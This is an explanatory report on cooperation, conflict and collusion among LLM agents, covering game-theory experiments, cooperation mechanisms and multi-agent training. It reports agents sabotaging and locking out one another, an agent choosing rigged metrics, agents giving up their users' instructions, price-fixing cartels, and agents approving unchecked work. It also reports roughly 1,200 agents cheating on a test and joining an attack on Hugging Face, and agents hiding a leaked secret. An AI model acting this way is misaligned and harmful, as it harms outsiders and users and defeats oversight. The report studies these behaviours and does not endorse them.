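| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96% | 93% |

The size of the drop depends heavily on the developer. Claude barely changed, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without explicit reasoning.

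Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through its decision in steps. Its contribution rate fell from 96% with one step to 33% with fifteen. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Such a step pushes the model towards defecting, so the number of steps may not be the only cause of the fall.

In a single game, a player who only wants to earn more should keep the money. Li and Shirado therefore also had groups play ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but GPT-4o then contributed less and less. In groups with two of each, cooperation ended below 50%. The models were told only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 had little basis for predicting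 that contributing early would earn it more later.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents punish and reward each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each. In every round, each agent first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions got 20 more tokens, and could spend one to either take three tokens from another member or give that member one. The prompts did not state a goal.

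Agents running on o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 tokens, and those on o1-preview 9.2. Agents on the four models without explicit reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7. But with o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This goes against the idea that more reasoning always means less cooperation.

The high-effort agents still earned the least, about 37 tokens a round. They would have earned 40 each if they had all contributed nothing and neither rewarded nor punished each other. They punished almost as often as they rewarded, and each punishment destroyed four tokens in total, so trying to enforce cooperation probably lost them more tokens than it gained.

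Tewolde and colleagues tested models in CoopEval's games without any mechanism to support cooperation. The four models from 2025 or later nearly always defected, including two variants that did not reason first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers suggest this is because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. But they had also told every agent to maximise its own points, so the models that defected were following instructions. These models might still cooperate if a user asked them to be fair.

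### Four mechanisms and one theorem

CoopEval, presented at ICML in 2026, compares four cooperation mechanisms, which are rules or institutions that make cooperation pay without changing the agents' goals:

- Repetition: the same agents play again and see what everyone did in earlier rounds.
- Reputation: agents get new partners each round and see their records. One version shows only a partner's own recent games. The other also shows the games of its former partners, their former partners, and so on.
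- Mediation: each agent can let a third party choose for it. The mediator's plan is public and depends on who else has delegated.
- Contracts: agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

A mediator for Ana's and Ben's assistants could cooperate for both if both delegate to it, and defect for one that delegates alone. If Ben's assistant delegates, Ana's gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating. If Ben's doesn't delegate, Ana's gets the same payoff by delegating as by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting.

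Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in principle. Take any game with a Nash equilibrium $s^*$, such as both assistants defecting, and an outcome $a$ that every player prefers, so that

$$u_i(a) > u_i(s^*) \quad \text{for every player } i$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. The players can then get the payoffs of $a$ in a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody could gain by changing strategy at any later point either, so every threat is one the player would actually carry out. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round.

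The proof uses grim-trigger strategies and variations on them. For reputation, it needs the version in which records go back without limit. If agents see only recent rounds or only their partner's own games, the theorem gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. The theorem also assumes that players see past actions correctly, that mediators do what they announced, and that contract payments arrive. It shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Everyone defecting throughout is also an equilibrium, so agents still have to find the cooperative one.

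### How much each mechanism helped

To test this, Tewolde and colleagues used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played in every possible combination, making over 50,000 decisions. The prompts left out the games' names so that the models could not just recall the textbook answer.

The agents played four social dilemmas. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the threshold for $\delta$ is 0.5, as in Ana and Ben's game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each gain by undercutting the other's price. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. The public goods game had three players. For repetition and reputation, $\delta$ was 0.8 and agents saw the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed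 a mediator or contract, and the group voted on which to use.

In the scores below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The averages are as published, and the columns for single games show the published payoffs converted to the same scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
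| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, longer records | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Contracts outperformed the other methods mainly in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, repetition did about as well as mediation and contracts, so it may be enough for two agents that expect to meet often. With three players, an agent that defects to punish one free-rider also hurts the third player, whereas a contract can penalize the free-rider alone.

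Contracts were also easier for weaker models to use. One good proposal was often enough, because the other agents only had to recognise and accept it. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest.

Contracts divided the gains unevenly, which the average does not show. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, well below its 0.86 under mediation. In the public goods game it averaged less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, though that figure is very uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, so a firm that relies on contracts has to check what its agent signs.

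### What happens when users switch to better-paid agents

Even if most agents cooperate at first, users might switch to models that exploit them. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics. Every model starts with an equal share of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, model $i$'s share $x_i$ changes to

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,e^{0.1\,u_i}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{0.1\,u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is its average payoff against the current population. If one model keeps earning a point more than another, its share relative to the other grows by about 10% per step.

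Without a mechanism, GPT-4o lost points by occasionally cooperating, the simulation removed it, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With a mechanism, the models that failed to cooperate lost out instead, and average scores rose to 0.992 for repetition, 1.000 for mediation and 0.999 for contracts. The simulation did not include reputation, because an agent's score under that mechanism depends on a whole history of changing partners rather than one match-up.

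Repetition gained the most, which is encouraging because it needs no mediator or enforceable payments. But the simulation selected among only six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit the others. A population of cooperators would be an attractive target for an agent designed to exploit it.

### Why more reputation data did not help

The longer records ought to be more useful. Suppose Ben's assistant defected in its last game. This is a warning if its partner was honest, but if the partner was a known cheat, Ben's assistant may have been punishing it and deserves no punishment in return. The theorem's strategy for reputation therefore marks an agent as bad only for defecting when all its partners were in good standing. Checking their standing requires records of their earlier games as well.

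The agents did worse with this information in all four games. The gap in the averages is within the margin of error, but shorter records also worked better than longer ones in a separate prisoner's dilemma test. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models don't handle long histories well. Under reputation, the agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations, far more than under any other mechanism.

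In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round, when no agent had a record yet. Agents then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, so early defections spread from one pairing to the next. Agents even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

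Tewolde, the lead researcher, adds in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the agents had no way to agree on how to interpret a record. A shared rule, such as the one in the proof, might have changed the ranking. The result applies to two particular designs, not to reputation in general. In a fifth game, the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice as long as the partner does too, both forms of reputation scored higher than any other mechanism.

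### Telling agents how similar they are

Two copies of one model will often make the same choice. If both have this information, each may reason that if it cooperates, its partner probably will too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reason this way when they receive a similarity score.

In their model, both agents plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting. It assumes that its partner will make the same switch with probability $b$ and otherwise stay with the plan. In Ana and Ben's game, defecting then earns

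$$b \times 1 + (1-b) \times 5 = 5 - 4b$$

which is no better than 3 if $b \geq 0.5$. This is the same condition as for repetition, with the chance of a matching choice in place of the chance of another meeting.

The reasoning is controversial. A causal decision theorist counts only the effects of a choice, and would defect however similar the two assistants are, because what Ana's does has no effect on what Ben's does. An evidential decision theorist would cooperate, because they treat the choice as evidence of what the partner will do.

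Six of the nine models that Kundu and colleagues tested in the prisoner's dilemma always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated once similarity reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its games, and never cooperated above that level. The similarity signal was much less effective with more than two players.

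The models were also poor at judging whether a score was informative. When Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated it as noise, and even these two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A dishonest agent could exploit this by advertising a false score.

When the similarity scores came from real comparisons, the result depended on the questions used. Models that compared their answers on very difficult exam questions looked so different that they almost always defected. Comparing moral judgements or personality gave a score of about 0.72 on CoopEval's scale. Kundu and colleagues rank this second, just above mediation, but they seem to compare a score from the prisoner's dilemma alone with averages over four games. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts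 all scored higher.

### Deciding who gets paid what

In Ana and Ben's game, both sides contribute equally. When agents contribute unequally, a contract also has to specify how to divide the gains. This requires credit assignment, working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result.

Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Coop*, use a game called Escape Room. One agent can pull a lever at a cost of 1 point, which lets the other through a door worth 10. Without a payment, neither wants to pull the lever. They divide the joint gain of 9 using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

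$$\phi_i = \sum_{C} \frac{|C|!\,(N-|C|-1)!}{N!}\Big(R(C \cup \{i\}) - R(C)\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $C$ is any group of them without agent $i$, and $R$ is what a group can earn. The formula averages what agent $i$ adds when it joins the group, over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. In Escape Room, whichever agent joins first adds nothing and the second adds 9, so each deserves 4.5. The agent at the door should therefore give the other 5.5.

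In the first stage of Shapley-Coop, agents consider whether their planned actions help or harm the others, and offer or request payment. In the second stage, after the task, they estimate their contributions and negotiate the final amounts. With DeepSeek-V3, agents that could not negotiate never cooperated reliably in Escape Room, and agents with ordinary negotiation cooperated only sometimes. Agents that used only the first stage cooperated but often split the points unfairly. Agents that used both stages ended with close to 4.5 points each.

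For larger tasks, it is hard to know what the team would have earned without a given agent. The second-stage formula that Hua and colleagues print counts only what an agent added to the complete team. In Escape Room, this would credit each agent with all 9 points, so the agents would still have to bargain over the difference.

Their results in a simulated software company were less convincing. They compared the agents' rewards with a benchmark based on items such as lines of code and approved decisions. When the agents built a body-mass calculator, the technology chief and the programmer each got 25% of the reward. Under the benchmark, the technology chief should have received at most 11.7% and the programmer at least 30.9%.

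### Who could enforce the agreement

In these experiments, the program running the game tracks every move and transfers the points. Ana's and Ben's firms have no such program, so someone has to know what the assistants agreed, check whether they kept to it, and penalize any assistant that didn't.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats a contract as a record that all the agents can see and sign, so that they know what they agreed and an outside authority knows when to step in. It compares contracts in forms ranging from formal notation to ordinary language, and reports that agents bargain poorly when their positions are unequal.

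Finding out whether they kept to it is harder. Nobody can tell that Ana's assistant hid a free hour without looking at her calendar, which she wanted to keep private. Suppose an inspector catches a defector with probability $q$ and wrongly accuses an honest agent with probability $f$. The payment then has to satisfy

$$t > \frac{2}{q-f}$$

With perfect detection, a payment of just over 2 is enough. If the inspector catches half of the defectors and wrongly accuses one honest agent in ten, the payment has to be more than 5. Honest agents would then lose more than half a point per meeting to false accusations, before counting any payments they receive.

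A company that hosts both assistants on its platform could hold a deposit from each and pay it out when one defects. The two firms could also sign an ordinary contract, but neither would sue over a single badly timed meeting. A scheduler that sees both calendars could act as the mediator if neither firm controls it, but it would be a small central controller that the agents choose to obey. The two mechanisms that scored highest in CoopEval thus depend on an outside party that independent agents may not have.

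Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" stating what infrastructure a mechanism needs, what it guarantees, and how it has failed in tests. For Ana and Ben, who expect to meet again, repetition needs the least infrastructure, because each assistant only has to remember how the last meeting went and notice when the other has cheated. Strangers who meet once need someone to hold the deposits. That party should also check what the contract is for, since two sellers could use the same arrangement to fix prices.

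## Handling conflict, false reports and collusion

An agent that is willing to cooperate can still misjudge whether another agent is hostile or just following different instructions, whether to believe a report, and whether a joint plan harms outsiders. For example, Ana's assistant might book the large meeting room for Tuesday and find an hour later that the booking has disappeared. Ben's assistant may have deleted it to cause trouble, or Ben may just have asked for the same room. If Ben's assistant then reports that the room is closed for repairs, Ana's assistant has to decide whether to believe it. The two assistants might also settle the conflict by dividing the best rooms between them for the rest of the year, which suits both users but leaves their colleagues without a room.

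### Three agents with incompatible orders

In an experiment reported in August 2026, Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model the same Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. All three could change the machine that ran the program, and none knew at the start that the others existed. The obstacle was always another agent with different instructions. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 per model.

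With every model, the agents soon treated the others' actions as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and disguised what they were doing, and the sabotage grew more aggressive over time. Yet an agent that keeps installing a working version in its own language is probably only trying to get that version running.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, which Anthropic calls passivity. A run ended in a truce if all three agents agreed on how to end the conflict, and the remaining runs never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, agents left written apologies, removed their harmful programs and asked for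 a human to step in.

The 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before later reversing this. On a real system, the lockout might do damage before it is reversed. The three agents also ran on the same model, so Mythos 5 might not reach a truce as easily with another firm's agent. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had deliberately trained for cooperation. If it had, the result would be weak evidence that more capable models become peaceful by themselves.

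### Settling the matter by tournament

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and let the winner keep the program. In one run, the agent working in Rust expected to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and handed over the program.

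The tournament ended the sabotage, and the losing agents kept to the agreement even though nobody was there to enforce it. But they also gave up their users' instructions, which they had no authority to do. A user might want Go because the staff already know it, which a performance test does not measure. The contest was also less fair than it looked, because the agent with the most to gain had helped choose the measure.

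Agents can reasonably settle what their users left open, such as who works first, but they shouldn't settle the users' actual disagreement. If Ana has ruled out Fridays, her assistant shouldn't book one just because it lost a coin toss to Ben's. The three programming agents would have served their users better by stopping, leaving the original program in place and reporting that their orders conflicted. Anthropic counts both kinds of ending as truces, so fewer than 98% of the runs may have ended as the users would have wished.

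### One unreliable source among four

To test whether agents notice lies, Anthropic had a listener make 10 to 15 decisions per run about a world it could not see, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth, and their reports overlapped, but one of them also lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

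Suppose two honest scouts report that the hill road takes 50 minutes, a third scout lies and reports 20, and the listener knows that the valley road takes 45. A listener that averages the reports gets 40 minutes and wrongly takes the hill road. A listener that drops a scout once two others contradict it gets 50 and takes the valley road. Anthropic compared the models with both rules and found that newer models came closer to the one that drops contradicted scouts. Mythos 5 made about 85% of its routing decisions correctly even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

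The listener could catch the liar because other scouts had seen the same things. A false report is harder to catch when everyone receives it at once from an apparent authority. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, the company Emergence AI tested this in simulated towns of ten agents each. On the tenth day, all the agents saw a forged memo from the town's administrator about a planned law that would shut down their world. No town's agents checked the memo before acting. The town running on Gemini passed a law in response within 78 minutes. Some agents in the DeepSeek town did check the memo and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude town took two days to correct it.

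According to Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway*, agents could also pass the false information on as if it were true. An agent that hears the same claim from nine neighbours may treat this as strong confirmation even if all nine got it from the same memo, so it has to ask where each of them got the claim.

### Why more distrust is not the answer

A developer could make agents more suspicious of every report, but this would make hidden-profile problems harder, because there the decisive facts each come from a single agent. Suppose one of four agents reports that a job candidate holds a rare licence. The others had put the chance of this at 20%. If the candidate has the licence, the agent reports it 90% of the time. If the candidate doesn't, the agent wrongly reports it with probability $f$. After the report, the others should believe it with probability

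$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + f \times 0.8}$$

For a careful agent with $f = 0.05$, this is 82%. If the others distrust everyone and assume $f = 0.4$, they calculate only 36% and ignore a fact that was probably true.

Estimating $f$ for each source helps. If two independent witnesses contradict a scout, the other agents should trust it less. But they should not trust an agent less for lack of confirmation if it was the only one in a position to know. They can ask it for evidence, such as the page of the application that mentions the licence. Anthropic points out that people have courts, peer review and reputations to make this kind of conditional trust work, while agents usually meet without any record of one another.

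### Sellers that match each other's prices

Trust between agents can help them carry out plans that harm others. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on pricing, separates explicit collusion, such as messages over a side channel, from tacit collusion, in which sellers use only public information. Anthropic observed both kinds of behaviour in a pricing game with three to eight agents, each given the same wholesale price and told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board when they had no direct channel.

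Matching prices alone doesn't prove collusion, because sellers in fierce competition also end up with the same price. The level matters, and another version of the game has a clear benchmark for it. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two agents set prices for 300 rounds and could not communicate. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and seller $i$ sells

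$$q_i = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units at price $p_i$. The formula implies the following results per round, where the buyers' surplus is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid.

| Both sellers charge | Profit of each seller | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47, the Nash equilibrium of a single round | 22 | 72 |
| 1.93, the price a monopolist would set | 34 | 33 |

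If the two sellers move to the monopoly price, they earn about 23 more in total and the buyers lose about 39. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price can earn about 41 once. The threat of a permanent price war deters undercutting if the chance of another round is at least about 0.4, by the same calculation as for Ana and Ben's repeated meetings. Repetition therefore supports high prices in the same way it supports honest scheduling.

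Fish and colleagues found evidence of this reasoning in agents running on GPT-4, which charged more than the equilibrium price although nobody had told them to collude. When the researchers reset a run and added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes, the agent set higher prices.

But the result depends on the setting. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports prices ranging from near the monopoly level down to the competitive equilibrium, depending on how the sellers set up their agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one feature of the sellers at a time. A patient agent in their test is told to maximise profit over a long period.

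| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Using models of different sizes hardly helped, because the smaller model followed the larger one. A regulator that wants competition would do better to look at the number of sellers and what they know.

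### A large group with an unauthorised aim

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes unauthorised cooperation among OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Greenblatt and two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate environments helped each other cheat on a test, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The most common reason they gave for joining was to learn how the test was scored.

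The agents cooperated impressively. They shared discoveries and worked on joint projects for days, and some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. By contrast, the o3 agents in Yadav and colleagues' game would not share a fact even when they lost nothing by doing so. The incident harmed Hugging Face but left no agent in the group worse off. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses it to argue for defining collusion by its harm, whether or not the agents acted secretly or intended it.

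At least one agent correctly reasoned that another agent's actions were malicious, and it decided not to take part in the plan. The investigation quotes this reasoning.

### Does better cooperation bring more collusion?

Sharing information, trusting partners and keeping agreements help both honest teams and cartels, so training that strengthens these behaviors could strengthen both. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes training its agents to work under an orchestrator made them more inclined to defer to other agents, and that this contributed to the July incident. Some agents justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were doing it.

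The incident can't show how much of the behaviour came from that training. Anderson notes that agents probably found the group only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. But he also gives an example of collusion that came from training. In a simulated business competition, Claude models formed illegal cartels, which Anthropic attributed to business training and to training against hostile agents. The cartels disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

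The usual reply is that rules, oversight and attention to third parties can prevent harmful cooperation while preserving the useful kind. Enforced rules have the most experimental support. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two agents decide how much of two products to make. The agents could collude by each taking over one product. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without rules and in 44% when the prompt prohibited it. It fell to 5.6% when an ordinary program monitored the market, issued warnings and fined offenders between 35% and 100% of a round's profit.

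Written prohibitions work in some settings but not others. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to an instruction not to collude on prices. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' game, the same model colluded slightly more under a written ban. The games and the wording differed, so a firm would have to test its own instruction.

Garra compared three remedies in the pricing game, using a prompt that had led to high prices.

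| Remedy | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | 1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Deductions from profit for overpricing | 1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price is 1.47 in the first three rows and 1.38 in the last. The ranking is tentative because it is based on seven runs each and a single model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

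Penalties also failed in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), which tested pairs of agents that had to check each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy and were rewarded for approving the work. Once they had begun to approve unchecked work, a penalty had no significant effect, and many continued even after learning that the reward had stopped. When Cahyono repaired the fault that had made checking impossible, they immediately began rejecting bad work. The result may differ from the pricing game because a seller can always lower its price, while these agents had no honest way to do their job.

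The July incident is a poor test of oversight, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for those evaluations. Another test suggests that asking agents what they did can uncover behavior they didn't report. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes an AE Studio experiment in which a group of agents offered to help coding agents in return for a secret the coding agents had been told to protect. The coding agents gave it away in 15% of trials, compared with 2% on an ordinary forum, though GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request in 50 trials. Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the secret told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Agents that had learned to hide their cooperation might not admit it.

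There is less evidence that agents can be relied on to consider third parties on their own. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered twelve models a secret advantage over their competitors. Models that refused the advantage when it was described as unfair accepted it when the wording was neutral, including leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. They seem to have responded more to the description than to the effect on the other competitors.

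An agent may also see too little of a plan to judge it. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks for separate copies of Claude, so no copy had an obvious reason to refuse. Checking one agent at a time would miss the plan for the same reason. Someone has to review what the whole group is doing, even if nobody directs the group.

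## Training agents to cooperate

Contracts, penalties and monitors act on agents that are already trained. Developers can also try to train agents to cooperate by having them practise in groups.

Language models have mostly been trained on tasks they do alone. A model answers a question or repairs a program, and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. An assistant that learned scheduling from complete calendars never had to ask another agent for a free hour, wait for a reply or announce a change of plan, so it was never rewarded for doing these things well.

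Self-play doesn't automatically fill this gap. In a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown of OpenAI explained that self-play works very well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In those games, it converges on a policy that does not lose on average to any opponent. It has no such guarantee in cooperative tasks such as the lever game.

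### One round of group training

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the AAAI conference, model a group of LLM agents as a Dec-POMDP, so all the agents share one reward. Their algorithm, MAGRPO, extends a common method for training single models. One round goes as follows:

1. Pick a task and give each agent its own prompt.
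2. Have each agent write several responses. The agents' first responses together form one joint attempt, their second responses another, and so on.
3. Score each joint attempt with a single number.
4. If the task has more turns, show the agents any feedback and let them continue.
5. Compare each attempt's score with the average of the group.
6. Adjust every agent so that its responses in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

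The comparison in the fifth step is the advantage,

$$\hat{A}_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R_t^{(k)}$$

where $R_t^{(g)}$ is the total reward of attempt $g$ from turn $t$ onwards and $G$ is the number of attempts. If four attempts score 10, 6, 2 and 0, the average is 4.5 and the advantages are 5.5, 1.5, −2.5 and −4.5.

Group training takes a lot of compute because every agent must respond on every turn of every attempt. Two agents making eight attempts at a four-turn task write 64 responses, and if the reward comes only at the end of each attempt, the developer gets just eight scores.

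This is centralised training for decentralised execution, because the agents need the program that compares joint scores only during training. Many such methods also train a critic, a model that uses all the agents' observations to estimate how well the team will do. Liu and colleagues use the group average instead, because standard critics work poorly with the enormous number of texts that LLM agents can read and write.

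### Partners that change while an agent learns

When an agent trains alone, its task usually stays the same while it improves. In a group, an agent's partners are part of its task, so the task changes as they learn. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

Suppose Ana's assistant proposes mornings 90% of the time and Ben's proposes them 10% of the time. They choose the same time in only 18% of cases, so each learns to move towards the other's habit. If both switch completely, to 10% and 90%, they still match in 18% of cases. If each moves a quarter as far, to 70% and 30%, they match in 42%.

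When two agents share a reward, small learning steps based on accurate estimates improve the team's expected score, because both agents are improving the same number. One agent's improvement can make the other worse off if their rewards are separate, and Liu and colleagues note that agents learning independently are not guaranteed to converge.

### Working out who deserves the credit

A shared score doesn't show how much each agent contributed. Suppose one agent researches a report and another writes it. Good research is worth 6 points, good writing is worth 2, and having both adds another 2. An agent's marginal contribution is how much lower the score would have been if that agent had done bad work.

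| Research | Writing | Team score | Advantage given to both agents | Researcher's marginal contribution | Writer's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 10 | +5.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Good | Bad | 6 | +1.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 2 | −2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | −4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The shared reward encourages bad writing in the second row, because the research was good, and discourages good writing in the third, because the research was bad. Over all four rows these errors cancel out. Good writing gets an average of +1.5 and bad writing −1.5, and this 3-point gap matches the gap in the writer's marginal contributions. But if training sampled only the two middle rows, the writer would get +2 for bad work and −2 for good work. A shared reward therefore favors good work on average, but training with it takes many attempts, and more agents add more noise.

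Marginal contributions are less noisy but harder to obtain, because they depend on what would have happened if one agent's work had been different. The developer has to rerun the task with that agent's work replaced or have a critic estimate the result. Jakob Foerster and others used a critic in 2018 in a method called counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients.

Credit assignment is also a problem for a single agent. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, simple reinforcement learning requires identifying which of more than 100,000 tokens led to a right answer. In a group, that token could be in any agent's text.

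### What trained pairs achieved

Liu and colleagues first had two Qwen3-1.7B agents write a short and a long summary of the same post. After training, the pair reached 94.5% of the maximum reward, while a single Qwen3-4B model reached 36.7% and took three times as long. But the reward measured the lengths of the summaries, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of linking words. Only the pair had trained on this reward, so the gap is poor evidence that its summaries were better.

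The coding experiment has a fairer comparison. One agent wrote a helper function, another wrote the main function, and they could not communicate. Liu and colleagues tested the pair on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, and on a second set of problems that divide naturally into parts. The table gives the share of program tests passed.

| System | HumanEval | Divisible problems |
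|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| The same model after training on the task | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Two untrained 3B agents, working in parallel | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Two untrained 3B agents, one after the other | 56.4% | 55.2% |
| Two 3B agents trained together, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Two 3B agents trained together, with error reports | 68.4% | 75.0% |

Training together helped the pairs. With one turn each, the trained pair beat the trained single model only on the divisible problems. The best pair beat the single model on both sets of problems, but it also received error reports that the single model did not.

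The reward included a bonus when the main function used the helper properly. On problems too simple to divide, this led the pairs to write main functions that merely wrapped the helper. On other problems, the pairs divided the work usefully. In some cases, the helper did the core work and the main function added a backup in case the helper failed.

### Keeping track of the task and the partner

In longer tasks, an agent has to infer from a growing record of messages what its partner knows and will do next. Chen, Liu and Amato propose a method for this, BCMAAC, in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (October 2026).

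One of their tasks shows the difficulty. An explorer agent can read files but not change them, and an editor agent can change files but not look at them. Before the editor can move a file, the explorer must find it and send its location in an earlier turn.

In BCMAAC, a network with a memory condenses the facts available to an agent, such as file locations and received messages, into a "belief" that the agent uses alongside its text history. During training, the network also predicts what the partner will do and hidden facts about the task. The training program checks these predictions against the complete record of the episode, so the network learns from every turn even if the reward only comes at the end.

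A critic sees the beliefs of both agents, $\mathbf{c}_t$, and estimates the team's future reward, $V(\mathbf{c}_t)$. The advantage of a turn is

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(\mathbf{c}_{t+1}) - V(\mathbf{c}_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward received in that turn and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose success is worth 1 point, and the explorer's message raises the team's estimated chance of success from 40% to 70%. Ignoring the discount, that turn earns an advantage of 0.3 before anyone has moved a file. This helps assign credit to the right turn, but both agents still get the same advantage, so it does not separate the explorer's contribution from the editor's.

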